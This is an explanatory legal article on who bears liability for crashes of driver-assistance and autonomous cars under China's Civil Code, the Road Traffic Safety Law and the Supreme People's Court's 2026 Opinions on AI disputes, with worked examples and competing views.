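# Liability for crashes involving driver-assistance and autonomous vehicles under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions on AI disputes

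## Driver assistance, automated driving and Chinese accident law

China has no special statute on who pays when a car with driver assistance or automated driving causes harm. Courts decide these cases under two general laws, the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued its first rules for AI disputes, the 24-article *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* ("the Opinions"). One passage on cars covers who compensates crash victims, what sellers may claim about a car's abilities, and who must give the driving data to the court.

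The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) noted in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that China has no AI statute yet, and described its approach as making full use of existing laws. Zhou Jiahai and colleagues in the court's Research Office published an explanatory article the same day (hereafter "the drafters' commentary"). According to the commentary, as 安 (2026) reported in *读懂最高法新规* for the business news outlet Yicai, the existing rules on traffic accidents and defective products apply to cars until the legislature adopts special ones. Determining liability for a crash with the system switched on therefore starts with the rules for ordinary cars.

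### Two levels of automation

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate, for example to keep a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the vehicle ahead on a motorway. A mandatory national standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines driver assistance as a system that helps with steering and speed under specific design operating conditions, on the premise that the driver continuously observes the traffic and controls the vehicle, according to 刘 (2026), *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, an article in the newspaper National Business Daily. Design operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the engineers built the system. 刘 also describes a familiar pattern in recent crashes, in which the system switches itself off about a second before the impact and tells the driver to take over, although under the definition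 the driver should have been in control throughout.

An everyday example of automated driving is the taxi service that the technology company Baidu started in Wuhan in May 2022. A passenger orders a taxi by phone, and it arrives with nobody at the wheel. The system does all the driving within its design operating conditions. The law firm Zhong Lun's survey of the field, *智能汽车风控全景报告* (2025), opens with this example.

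Engineers classify driver assistance as level 2 and below, and automated driving as level 3 and above. As 沈 (2024) notes in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, a study in a Waseda University law journal, the Chinese classification closely follows the American one. At level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, but a driver must respond to its request to take over when it can no longer do so. At level 4 nobody has to respond, so a taxi can run with an empty driver's seat. Advertising has blurred the distinction, since "smart driving" (智能驾驶) can mean either technology. Zhang Ning of the robotaxi company Pony.ai told National Business Daily that functions below level 3 should not be called automated driving.

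Most new cars in China have driver assistance. In 2026 so far, 70.5% of passenger cars had a level 2 system, according to Guo Shougang, an official of the industry ministry, quoted in 唐 (2026), *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*, a Xinhua report of 27 July. The share with navigation assistance, a more capable form in which the car also follows a route, was 34.2%. These are shares of new cars, according to a ministry statement earlier that month in IT之家's *工信部：我国搭载组合驾驶辅助乘用车新车市场渗透率达到70%* (2026), so the share among all cars on the road is presumably lower. Level 3 is far rarer. Guo mentioned only a first batch of models in specific areas, and Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told 安 that there are almost no autonomous vehicles on the road outside tests and demonstration projects. For now, the typical dispute concerns a level 2 car with a person in the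 driver's seat.

A person who uses driver assistance remains the driver in law. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases, decisions meant to steer other courts. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that under these cases drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on the assistance. In one case, the court convicted a drunk man of dangerous driving after he used a device to defeat the system's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. That criminal conviction does not settle whether a carmaker must compensate a crash victim.

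### Fault as the default

Chinese tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, starts from fault. Under article 1165 of the National People's Congress's *Civil Code of China* (2020), a person is liable if they infringe another's rights through fault and cause damage. Fault means intent or negligence. 沈 divides negligence into failing to foresee a foreseeable harm and foreseeing a harm but being over-confident that it will not happen. A driver who knows that the lane-keeping system loses the markings in heavy rain, and reads messages anyway, is negligent through over-confidence.

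The victim generally has to prove fault. A statute may instead presume fault and require the defendant to disprove it, or, under article 1166, impose liability regardless of fault. Where no such statute applies, article 1165 governs. Article 3 of the Opinions applies the same rules to artificial intelligence and lists what a judge should weigh in deciding whether someone was at fault, including how autonomous the system was and how far its user could foresee and control the harm.

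A case from outside the car industry shows why this default matters. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a decision that the Hangzhou Internet Court publicised in December 2025. A user had asked a generative AI tool about college applications, received false information and sued the provider. The court held that the tool was not a "product", so the stricter rules for defective products did not apply, and it considered instead whether the provider had been careless. The user lost because the provider had screened for illegal content, warned users about the tool's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy. A carmaker in the same position could not win just by proving it had been careful, because a car is a product.

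### Traffic accident liability

Article 1208 of the Civil Code requires courts to apply the road traffic safety laws together with the Code's own provisions. The central rule is article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法*, 2021). A full revision of that law went to the legislature for a first reading on 25 August 2026. Article 91 of the draft (*中华人民共和国道路交通安全法(修订草案)*) repeats article 76 almost word for word, so the reform would leave the basic scheme in place.

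Article 76 has a separate rule for crashes between motor vehicles, which applies once the compulsory insurer has paid. If only one driver was at fault, that driver pays the remaining loss; if both were, they divide it in proportion to their fault.

When a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the motor vehicle's side pays by default. It pays less if there is evidence that the other party was at fault, no more than 10% if the vehicle's side was not at fault, and nothing if the other party caused the collision on purpose. According to 沈, most scholars and courts read this as liability without fault, since even a blameless driver may owe something, while a minority sees only a presumption of fault. The wording is also awkward when neither side is at fault, because the first clause entitles the pedestrian to full compensation while the last limits the driver's liability to 10%.

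Courts justify the unequal treatment by pointing to the danger that cars pose. In a 2021 case from Suqian, in Jiangsu province, a car collided with an electric three-wheeler legally classed as a non-motor vehicle. The police found the three-wheeler's rider fully responsible, and the car's driver sued for the damage to the car. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that a car is faster, heavier and harder, so its driver has the greater duty to avoid danger.

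In practice much depends on the police. Under article 73 they issue a written accident finding that states the facts, the causes and each party's responsibility, and it serves as evidence in the civil case. 沈 gives the usual conversion into shares of the damages:

| Responsibility in the police finding | Usual share of the damages |
|---|---|
| Full | 100% |
| Main | 70% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Secondary | 30% |

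Judges generally adopt the police finding on responsibility, though it does not bind them. In one Guangxi case, a motorcycle hit a student who was crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing, and the police found the two equally responsible. The court instead assigned the motorcyclist main responsibility, partly because the motorcycle did not meet technical standards, and the appeal court agreed.

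Article 76 places liability on the "motor vehicle's side" (机动车一方), which some English translations of the Civil Code render as "the motor vehicle driver". The difference matters when a car drives itself. With an ordinary car, the person at the wheel normally pays. If the owner and user are different people, article 1209 makes the user liable and adds the owner only if the owner was at fault, for instance by lending the car to someone without a licence. In a fatal crash in Guangxi in 2020, the car belonged to the driver's brother, who had left it and its keys at home while he worked in another province. The court found the owner careless and ordered him to pay 30% of what remained after the insurer's payment.

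That order of payment comes from article 1213 of the Civil Code. Where the motor vehicle's side is liable, the money comes from three sources in turn:

1. The compulsory insurer pays up to the limit of its cover.
2. Any commercial insurer pays next, as its contract provides.
3. The liable person pays whatever is left.

Every car owner must buy the compulsory policy, but it covers only third parties. Under the standard terms, ZhongAn's *机动车交通事故责任强制保险条款*, the people inside the insured car, the policyholder and any driver the policyholder has allowed to use the car cannot claim. The policy has separate limits for death and disability, medical costs and property, and another set of limits for accidents in which the insured bears no responsibility. An owner whose car steers into a barrier with nobody else involved gets nothing from this policy, and so has a strong reason to seek compensation from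 the carmaker.

### Product liability

A claim against the carmaker rests on a different chapter of the Civil Code. Under article 1202, a producer is liable when a defect in its product causes damage to another person. A defect is essentially an unreasonable danger to people or to other property. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was at fault, so a carmaker with excellent quality control is still liable for damage caused by a single defective car. Article 1166 allows this kind of liability without fault only where a statute provides for it.

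Article 1203 lets the victim claim against either the producer or the seller, so a buyer can sue the local dealer instead of a distant manufacturer. Whichever of them pays may recover the money from the other if the other is ultimately responsible (recourse). Article 1206 requires a producer or seller that discovers a defect after the sale to warn customers, recall the product or take similar steps in time. One that knowingly keeps selling a defective product may owe punitive damages under article 1207 if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

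These articles apply in the same way regardless of who was driving. Traffic accident liability concerns how road users behaved, and product liability concerns the condition of the car, so the same crash can give rise to both.

### A brake failure in an ordinary car

Suppose a driver approaches a pedestrian crossing at a lawful speed in a car with no driver assistance. The driver presses the brake pedal, but the brakes fail because the car left the factory with a faulty seal in the brake system. The car hits a pedestrian who had a green light, causing a loss of one million yuan. For simplicity, assume that the compulsory policy pays 200,000 yuan and a commercial policy pays up to 500,000.

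The pedestrian can first claim under the traffic rules without knowing why the car failed to stop. If the vehicle's side is fully liable, the two insurers pay 700,000 yuan between them and the driver owes the remaining 300,000. The driver may argue that the 10% ceiling applies because nobody could have seen the faulty seal. The outcome would depend on the police finding and on how the court reads the awkward wording of article 76. It would also depend on whether the driver had carefully inspected the car before setting off, as article 21 of the Road Traffic Safety Law requires.

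The pedestrian can also claim compensation from the carmaker or the dealer under articles 1202 and 1203, even if the driver was not at fault. The pedestrian does not have to show that the carmaker was negligent, but the case is harder to prove because someone must examine the brakes and connect the seal to the collision. 沈 observes that victims therefore usually sue the driver, relying on the police finding, or sue the driver and the carmaker together. An owner who has compensated the victim can then seek reimbursement from the carmaker.

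If the car had struck another car, the product claim would matter more. Between motor vehicles, a driver without fault owes nothing beyond what the compulsory insurance pays, so the other motorist would have to claim the rest from the carmaker or the dealer. If the driver of the car with the bad brakes were injured, they would also have to claim from the carmaker or the dealer, because the car's own compulsory policy does not cover its driver.

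If the driver had ignored a brake warning light for two days, the driver's carelessness and the defect would together have caused a single injury, and the court would have to divide the damages, today under article 1172 of the Civil Code. Courts were already doing this years before the Opinions. 沈 reports a 2018 appeal judgment from Huzhou, in Zhejiang province, about an electric bicycle so heavy and fast that it legally counted as a motor vehicle, although its manual said otherwise. Its rider hit a pedestrian, and the police found the rider fully responsible. The courts nevertheless found the bicycle defective and held its producer liable for 20% of the damages and the rider for 80%. The police finding settled responsibility between the rider and the pedestrian but did not protect the producer.

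According to 安, the drafters' commentary prescribes the same sequence for cars with driver assistance or automated driving. The court first determines the liability of each party to the accident under the traffic rules. It then examines what caused the crash within each side, and applies product liability or ordinary fault liability to decide who finally bears the loss. The legal steps are the same for lane-keeping software as for the brake seal, but the proof is harder. An engineer can examine a broken seal in the wreck, whereas the main trace of a wrong steering command is the event record, the data a vehicle stores about what the system and the driver did before and during the crash. The carmaker often holds this data.

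## What the Opinions say about vehicles

The Opinions cover compensation for vehicle accidents in one article, the last in the part on wrongful harm (articles 3 to 11). The order of topics in the Supreme People's Court's announcement suggests that this is article 11 and that the article before it covers AI products in general. Article 20, one of the criminal provisions, covers devices that defeat driver monitoring in cars.

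### The vehicle article, clause by clause

In the wording that 安 reproduces, the article begins by stating that existing law governs liability when an autonomous vehicle or a car with driver assistance causes damage in a road accident. The relevant laws are the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. A pedestrian hit by a car in lane-keeping mode therefore has the same claim against the vehicle's side as a pedestrian hit by any other car, and does not need to know that the system was on to bring it.

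If a product defect in the vehicle caused the accident, the court should uphold a claim against the producer or the seller under the Civil Code's chapter on product liability. This rule covers both driver assistance and automated driving, and it leaves the burden of proof with the claimant.

The joint-claim clause applies only to cars with driver assistance, which account for most current cases according to the state broadcaster's report *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026). It covers cases where a vehicle defect and the driver's fault combine to cause the same harm. Suppose the lane-keeping system misreads the markings at roadworks and steers into a worker while the driver is looking at a phone. The worker may claim against the driver and the producer or seller together, and the court should support the claim. The clause refers to article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each wrongdoer owes its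 own share, or an equal share if the court cannot determine the shares.

Shen Weixing, head of an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, described this as sharing between human and machine (人机共担) in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). That phrase could mislead, because the producer or seller pays the machine's share. *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (方, 2026) describes liability as divided according to the fault of the driver and of the product. This could also mislead, because the clause pairs the driver's fault with a product defect, so a carmaker cannot avoid its share by proving that it was careful.

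According to the drafters' commentary, as 安 reports it, the clause helps victims obtain full compensation promptly, especially when the driver has no money and the insurance is too small. But if the producer owes only its own share, the victim of a bankrupt driver still does not receive the driver's share. However, the clause refers to article 1172 "and other provisions", which may leave room for article 1171, under which each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss if each wrong alone would have been enough to cause all of it.

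Under the advertising clause, a consumer can hold a producer or seller liable for false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation, intelligence, performance or uses, if those claims harmed the consumer's rights. The clause does not require a crash. A buyer who paid extra for "automated driving" and received only lane-keeping could rely on it, but a pedestrian hit by the car would need one of the other clauses because they did not buy it.

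Under the data clause, a court may require the producer, the seller, the operator or anyone else who controls the data to provide true and complete event records and other data needed to establish the facts. The court may request only what is necessary to find the cause of the accident. The word "may" leaves the decision to the judge, and the clause sets no penalty for refusing.

Under Article 20, a person who switches on driver assistance, evades its monitoring with a privately installed accessory and so causes a road accident faces prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. On this wording, prosecution requires an accident and an existing offence that covers the driver's conduct, so installing the accessory is not enough by itself. Shops sell such accessories under the name "smart-driving wonder tool" (智驾神器), and the commentary describes drivers who use them to travel for long periods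 with their hands off the wheel.

The commentary connects this rule with two earlier cases. One is guiding case 271, about the drunk man who slept in the passenger seat. The court sentenced him to one month and 15 days of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. He had caused no accident, but drunk driving is a crime in China even when nobody is harmed. Article 20 would apply to a sober driver with the same device only if the driver caused an accident.

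### AI products and the fault rule

The general article on AI products helps determine whether product liability applies. 孙 (2026) explains in *规则转译*, a Legal Daily essay, that AI products with a physical form, such as autonomous vehicles, fall under product liability because they directly affect the safety of people and property. The Opinions treat generative AI, which mainly produces information, differently. The Hangzhou Internet Court had already made a similar distinction in the case about false information on college applications.

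When a court decides whether an AI product is defective, it is to consider factors including the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. User control differs clearly between driver-assistance and autonomous vehicles, since a driver using lane-keeping can brake or steer at any moment, while a passenger in a robotaxi has almost no control.

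Article 3 keeps fault as the default basis of liability for everyone else. Other laws may provide exceptions, and the article names the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law among them. The court considers the system's autonomy, the user's ability to foresee and control the harm, how the defendant used the AI, how transparent the system was, and how serious and widespread the possible harm was. For developers and providers, it also considers which precautions they took and which were technically possible.

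Shen told CCTV News that the fault rule should not discourage innovation, because nobody is liable under it without fault. But article 3 leaves a carmaker's no-fault liability for defects unchanged, so this may reassure chatbot companies more than carmakers. In a crash, the fault rule matters mainly for people such as an inattentive driver, or an owner who lent the car to someone unfit to drive it. Article 3 lists factors for finding fault without ranking them, and Fang thinks the standard still needs to become more workable.

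### From the accident to the party who finally pays

Under the two-step method in the drafters' commentary, the court applies these rules first to settle liability between the parties to the accident, and then to decide who within each side finally pays.

Suppose a car with driver assistance drifts out of its lane and hits a van whose driver was speeding. After compulsory insurance pays, the van driver still has a loss of 100,000 yuan.

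1. **Between the two vehicles.** The court finds the drifting car's side 70% responsible and the van driver 30%. The van driver therefore bears 30,000 yuan, and the drifting car's side owes 70,000.
2. **Within the drifting car's side.** The court asks why the car drifted. If the driver turned the wheel by mistake, the driver owes the 70,000 yuan. If a software defect alone caused the drift, the producer or the seller is liable. If a defect and the driver's inattention combined, the driver and the producer or seller divide the 70,000 yuan between them.

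This order keeps a technical dispute about one car from affecting the whole case. The van driver was speeding whether or not the other car's software was faulty, so the 30,000 yuan does not change. The court can also use the police finding and the usual percentages for the first step, and it needs an expert on driving software only for the second.

The method is less clear about who pays the victim in the meantime. "Finally" could mean that the driver compensates the victim and then seeks recourse against the carmaker, or that the court orders the carmaker to pay the victim directly. The joint-claim clause lets the victim combine both steps in one lawsuit when the driver was also at fault. According to 安, the commentary says the parties may claim against the producer or seller if the defect was the only cause. That does not by itself release the driver. This matters most when the victim is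 a pedestrian, because even a blameless driver may owe something under article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law.

### Restated rules and new ones

孙 describes the Opinions as a translation of existing law into new settings, without a separate new system. The rules on vehicles fit that description well, and most of them have an obvious predecessor:

| Rule in the Opinions | Earlier basis | What the Opinions add |
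|---|---|---|
| Existing law governs | Civil Code and Road Traffic Safety Law | Express confirmation for driver assistance and automated driving |
| Producer or seller answers for defects | Product liability chapter and the court's interpretation on road accidents | Almost nothing |
| Joint claim against driver and producer or seller | Article 1172 of the Civil Code and individual judgments | An express rule for cars with driver assistance |
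| Liability for misleading advertising | Civil Code and Consumer Protection Law | A list of the claims about cars that can mislead |
| Data on the court's request | Courts' general power to collect evidence | Event records as an express category, and a list of who must supply them |
| Prosecution for defeating the monitoring | Criminal law and guiding case 271 | An express rule for accidents that result |

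The defect clause is the clearest restatement of existing law, because it repeats an earlier rule almost word for word. The Supreme People's Court issued a judicial interpretation on compensation for road accidents in 2012 and revised it in 2020 to match the new Civil Code. That interpretation already requires courts to uphold a claim against the producer or seller, under the product liability chapter, when a defect in a motor vehicle causes an accident. Since a car with driver assistance is a motor vehicle, a victim of faulty lane-keeping software could have relied on this rule before the Opinions.

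The Opinions do not say that a late handover to the driver is a defect, so a claimant still has to prove that it is. Carmakers could already be liable for defective products despite the driver's duty to watch the road. Both points qualify 刘's suggestion, in early press coverage, that the Opinions could end the practice of systems switching off a second before impact and leaving the blame with the driver.

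The joint-claim clause changes more. The older interpretation refers courts to the Civil Code's rules on multiple wrongdoers when several motor vehicles together injure a third party, but it has no matching rule for a driver and a carmaker. Some courts found their own solution. In 2018, for example, judges in Huzhou divided the damages between the rider of an electric bicycle and its producer. The Opinions now give every court the same guidance. They also complement the guiding cases of February 2026, which stressed the driver's duties and could have suggested that only the driver was responsible.

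### How the court drafted the text

The court set up a drafting group for the Opinions in 2025, according to *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026), a post on Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. Senior staff of the court's Research Office led the group because the subject went well beyond intellectual property, though the division for intellectual property cases contributed much of the work.

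The drafters studied policy documents, existing laws and foreign practice. They also reviewed questions about AI that judges had sent to the court's internal answer service (法答网) and rules that emerged from decisions in its case database. They then consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments, but not the general public.

In March 2026 Li Jian, the chief judge of the intellectual property division, spoke of a cautious approach to AI disputes that would draw rules from individual cases, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). On 20 April the court's vice-president, Tao Kaiyuan, discussed the draft guidelines at a press conference, according to Cao's *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (2026).

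Shen told 央视新闻 that the most contested issue during drafting was the fear that rules might hold back technology and industry. But members of the court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body on legal questions, insisted that companies could not take the profits without the liability, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜, 2026), an article in the court's own newspaper.

The committee asked for several changes to the draft, two of which affect car cases. It wanted a stronger message on crime, so the drafters added article 20, which includes the rule on evading driver monitoring. They also expanded article 17, so judges must now guide the parties in producing evidence on the disputed facts. Judges must also use expert witnesses, technical investigators and similar help on technical questions. These requirements could matter a good deal to a crash victim who has never seen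 an event record and does not know what to ask for.

The court published the Opinions on 7 September 2026, and they took effect the same day. Finder suspects the court chose the date to coincide with Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda, though no official source has confirmed this.

### An opinion instead of a judicial interpretation

The court issued an opinion rather than a judicial interpretation like the one it issued on road accidents in 2012. Supreme People's Court Monitor explains that the court intends its interpretations to last and often drafts them slowly. An opinion is quicker, which suits a subject where both the technology and the cases are changing. The court has also said that it left out questions on which it could not yet find agreement.

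Under the court's own rules, judicial interpretations have the force of law, and a judge who bases a decision on one must cite it. The Opinions do not have that status, but a guideline the court issued in 2018 allows judges to use its other normative documents in their reasoning. In a crash case, the judge would therefore base the decision on article 1172 or 1202 of the Civil Code and could refer to the Opinions to explain why that article applies.

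Lower courts nevertheless have good reason to follow the Opinions. The preamble states that they are meant to guide courts at all levels, and a judge who ignores them risks being reversed by an appeal court that follows them. Article 22 provides for guidance through the case database. *以人为本智能向善* (刘新源, 2026) reports that higher courts can also take over cases that involve major interests or could establish a rule. A first large claim over a fatal driver-assistance crash might well qualify.

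The Opinions' weaker legal form makes little practical difference for most of the vehicle article. The opening clause and the clauses on defects, joint claims and advertising all refer to statutes that bind the courts anyway, and the defect clause also closely matches a provision in the 2012 interpretation. The weaker form matters more for the data clause, which refers to no statute. If a carmaker refuses to provide an event record, the judge will have to rely on the general law of civil procedure to compel it to do so.

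The legislature may also begin to check such documents more closely. In its 2026 work report, the court emphasised bringing its normative documents into the recording-and-review system of the legislature's Standing Committee, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2026). Under that system, the committee checks whether documents are consistent with the law.

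### What the Opinions leave blank

The vehicle article does not specify when a driving system is defective. It names producers and sellers but not the companies that supply the software or sensors, and it does not settle who belongs to the "motor vehicle's side" when nobody is driving. The only gaps the court has specifically acknowledged concern copyright, namely whether AI output can be protected and whether developers may train models on other people's works.

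The joint-claim clause does not cover automated driving, which is the most visible omission. Zhang Li told 安 that this is probably because there is no driver whose fault could combine with the defect. He did not rule out that people in the car might have a duty to supervise it, but thought the court had too few real cases to draw a rule from.

According to 姜, the drafters plan to fill gaps first through reference cases and the internal answer service, then issue formal rules once courts have more experience. 方 expects automated driving to need its own guidance. The legislature may act before the court, since the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles.

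## Three views on who should pay after a crash

Because the vehicle article mostly refers back to existing statutes, people who disagree about who should pay can each find support in it. One view is that drivers should be responsible for crashes involving driver assistance, because a human is still legally expected to drive. Another is that carmakers should bear more of the loss, since they design the system, hold its data and shape what buyers expect of it. A third is that existing law is good enough until the legislature acts, and that heavier liability could slow a technology that may save lives. The Supreme People's Court has made statements that support each view, and some people hold one view about driver assistance and another about automated driving.

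### The driver answers for driver assistance

The main authority for this view is guiding case 271, the conviction of the drunk man who bypassed his car's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat. He appears in the case as Wang Mouqun (王某群); Chinese courts use "Mou" to hide part of a name. Xinhua reported that his car stopped near his destination that night in September 2025, blocking the road, and that passers-by found him asleep and called the police.

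Wei Zhezhe's People's Daily article *辅助驾驶，车主不能免责！* (2026) sets out the rule that the Supreme People's Court drew from Wang's case. The person who switches on driver assistance remains the driver, and someone who uses a privately installed accessory to evade the system's monitoring is legally responsible as the driver even when sitting in another seat. Without the second part of the rule, Wang could have argued that he was only a passenger.

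The drafters' commentary pairs this case with the dangerous-driving case of Sun Moudi (孙某迪), a reference case in the court's case database. According to 安, the two cases show that a drunk person who switches on driver assistance is as criminally liable as one who does not. Some drivers had believed otherwise and turned the system on after drinking, hoping for a lighter penalty or none.

Similar cases keep reaching the courts. In June 2026, the car news service Internet Info Agency reported that a man named Qiu drank with friends in Zhejiang province and then drove home on the motorway using a level 2 system. He had not hired a driver because he thought the system would get him home safely. He fell asleep, and the system stopped the car when he did not respond. In March 2026, the same service reported that Duan, a man from Jiangsu, slept for more than 100 kilometres before his car stopped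 in a motorway lane. The rear-end collision that followed involved two vehicles and injured several people. The court gave Duan the same detention and fine as Wang and also ordered him to pay civil compensation.

One argument for making drivers pay is that they have less reason to watch the road if they expect the carmaker to pay. Their attention matters because, with driver assistance, a person who is awake and sober can brake or steer at any moment, and can usually prevent a crash more easily than the engineer who wrote the software. Making drivers pay also helps victims, who can identify the driver at once, rely on the police finding, and collect from the driver's insurer without an expert report on the software.

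A crash in Jiangxi province shows the appeal and the weakness of this view. On 1 February 2026, a newly licensed driver named Pei took both hands off the wheel of a borrowed car on an expressway to try its driver-assistance system. When the system could not detect his hands, it slowed the car to a stop, and a large truck hit it from behind. Nobody was hurt. The police found Pei fully responsible, according to Internet Info Agency. Pei caused the stop by letting go of the wheel, but the police finding does not settle whether a well-designed car should stop on an expressway when its driver lets go.

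### Why a conviction does not decide who pays

The criminal court in Wang's case had to decide whether he had committed an offence. He had caused no accident, so there was no victim to compensate and no reason to examine the car for defects. Suppose his car had hit a cyclist, partly because a software defect kept it from recognising bicycles at night. Wang would still be guilty of drunk driving, and his conduct would be strong evidence of fault in the cyclist's civil claim. His fault would not release the producer from liability for the defect, because a civil court can hold two parties liable for one injury.

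English-language reports made the ruling sound broader than it was. Xinhua wrote that drivers retain "full" responsibility. In the Chinese wording that Wei Zhezhe gives, the driver is responsible for safety and bears the "corresponding" (相应) legal liability, which allows for somebody else to be liable too. The rule also covers only driver assistance, which excludes level 3 cars even though they are not fully autonomous. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) nevertheless describes human drivers as primarily responsible until cars reach full autonomy. eNCA's headline, *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, also does not distinguish driver assistance from autonomy.

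Guiding case 269, from the same batch, makes it harder to carry a finding of responsibility from one branch of law to another. In that case, a court acquitted Liu Moujiang (刘某江) of causing a traffic accident. The police sometimes assign a person full or main responsibility for fleeing the scene. According to Wei Zhezhe, the Supreme People's Court requires criminal courts in such cases to examine what caused the accident, and to disregard the flight if it neither caused the accident nor made it worse. By the same reasoning, a criminal conviction should not settle how a driver and a carmaker divide a civil loss.

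As 刘 points out, the court's later Opinions added the civil side that the February case had left out, which supports this reading.

Even in criminal law, some scholars would not hold the driver solely responsible. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* (2024), an article on crashes with driver assistance, distinguishes two new risks. One is a technical defect, for which the carmaker or the AI service provider may be guilty of negligently causing injury or death. The other is a mistake in the interaction between human and machine, for which the driver may be guilty of causing a traffic accident. The article limits the driver's duty of care by a principle of reliance, under which people may reasonably expect others to do their part. A driver who fails to take over is therefore guilty only if the duty to take over applied in that situation. For companies, the article bases the foreseeability of a defect on the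 technology of the time, and it would narrow their criminal liability when they and the driver were all negligent.

Much of the first view still holds. Drivers who sleep, drink or look at their phones are at fault, and a court will normally make them pay for it. But the guiding case does not support the further claim that they should also pay for the carmaker's defects.

### Carmakers should answer for more

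Ji Xuehong heads a research centre on innovation in the car industry at North China University of Technology. In an interview with National Business Daily before the Opinions appeared, he predicted that as level 3 and level 4 systems come into use, responsibility for accidents will extend from the driver to carmakers, suppliers of driving systems and other technology providers. He also argued that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof, since drivers and consumers usually cannot obtain the full driving data.

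Under Ji's proposal, a carmaker could use the same data to prove that a driver failed to take over or used the system outside the conditions it was built for. A company with good records and a safe product could therefore defend itself fairly cheaply. Companies with missing or unclear records would lose most. However, Ji's first point is a prediction about automated driving, so it gives little direct support for shifting losses in the level 2 crashes that courts see today.

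Zhou Qian (2026) argues from the consumer's side in *划清自动驾驶责任红线*, a commentary from the news site 中工网. After a crash, Zhou writes, the owner blames the car, the carmaker blames the driver for not taking over, and the insurer has no standard for settling the claim. The consumer bears the loss while the dispute continues. Zhou welcomes the Opinions, saying that carmakers can no longer use smart functions as an excuse to avoid responsibility for a crash and will have to put safety first when they develop new technology. Zhou also writes that courts are moving from asking only who was driving to asking whether the person was careful, whether the car had a defect and what the data show.

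Consumers must still prove a defect before the carmaker owes anything, so Zhou is too optimistic in promising that they no longer need to fear a crash for which nobody is held responsible. China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), an English version of Shen Weixing's television interview, goes further, wrongly suggesting that the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability whenever a car with driver assistance has an accident. The joint-claim clause applies only if the car had a defect.

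The court's own statements offer some support for this side. According to 安, the drafters' commentary justifies the joint-claim clause partly because it should give companies more reason to keep improving the safety of their products. 姜 reports that the judicial committee also insisted that profits come with liability, but the committee was discussing AI companies in general and did not propose a larger share for carmakers.

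The argument about expectations may be the strongest part of this view, because it applies to the cars people drive now. Qiu trusted his level 2 car to take him home while he was drunk. His mistake was serious, but others have made it too, and a company that sells a system to millions can foresee that some will trust it too much. Even Lei Jun, the head of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, has asked for strict rules on terms such as "smart driving" and "fully autonomous driving" to prevent exaggerated advertising. If a carmaker encourages drivers to relax, it seems unfair to let it rely entirely on their duty to stay alert.

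For automated driving, Wei Chao (2024), a lecturer in law at Soochow University, goes considerably further in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*. Wei argues that when a design defect causes a crash, the manufacturer has breached its duty of care and created a risk that the law does not allow. The user is not criminally liable, because they were entitled to rely on the system and could not have foreseen that it would break the traffic rules. In Wei's view, the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by pointing out that nobody can trace how the algorithm reached its decision, because negligence does not require it to have foreseen the exact chain of events. Like guiding case 271, this argument concerns criminal liability and does not fix anyone's share of the damages. It also assumes that the user has no duty to watch the road, but users of driver assistance do have that duty.

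Those who want drivers to pay fairly reply that designing a system and holding its data do not make a carmaker responsible for every crash in which someone used it. A carmaker that gives clear instructions, monitors the driver and sounds a timely warning may have done what buyers can reasonably expect. If it had to pay anyway, car prices would rise, and careful drivers would share the cost of crashes caused by careless ones. Whether the carmaker pays therefore depends largely on how broadly courts interpret "defect".

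### Existing law is enough for now

The drafters had little choice but to work with existing laws, since a court document cannot create a new system of liability, but they also defended this choice on its merits. The court announced that it would determine liability according to the harm that AI may cause in each setting and the nature and size of the risk. According to 姜, the drafting group told the judicial committee that different uses of AI call for different bases of liability, and that this follows from the Civil Code itself.

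Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, gives this position its fullest defence. He argues that courts should neither impose liability without fault on all AI nor require fault in every case. He favours fault as the starting point because he thinks it keeps excessive liability from suppressing innovation. Where lawyers still disagree, he thinks courts should gain experience before setting a rule, because a bad rule made in haste could become entrenched. He says the legal basis is already clear on some subjects, including product liability for autonomous vehicles.

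That last point limits how far his innovation argument supports lighter liability for carmakers, because they are liable for defects regardless of fault.

Shen Weixing offers a broader argument. He told CCTV News that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and compared the rules to a seat belt that lets an industry move fast. The English version in China Daily is milder, referring only to "significant risks" from a failure to develop technology. Applied to cars, the argument is that if automated driving causes fewer crashes than human drivers, each year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Liability heavy enough to cause such a delay could then hurt more people than it compensates.

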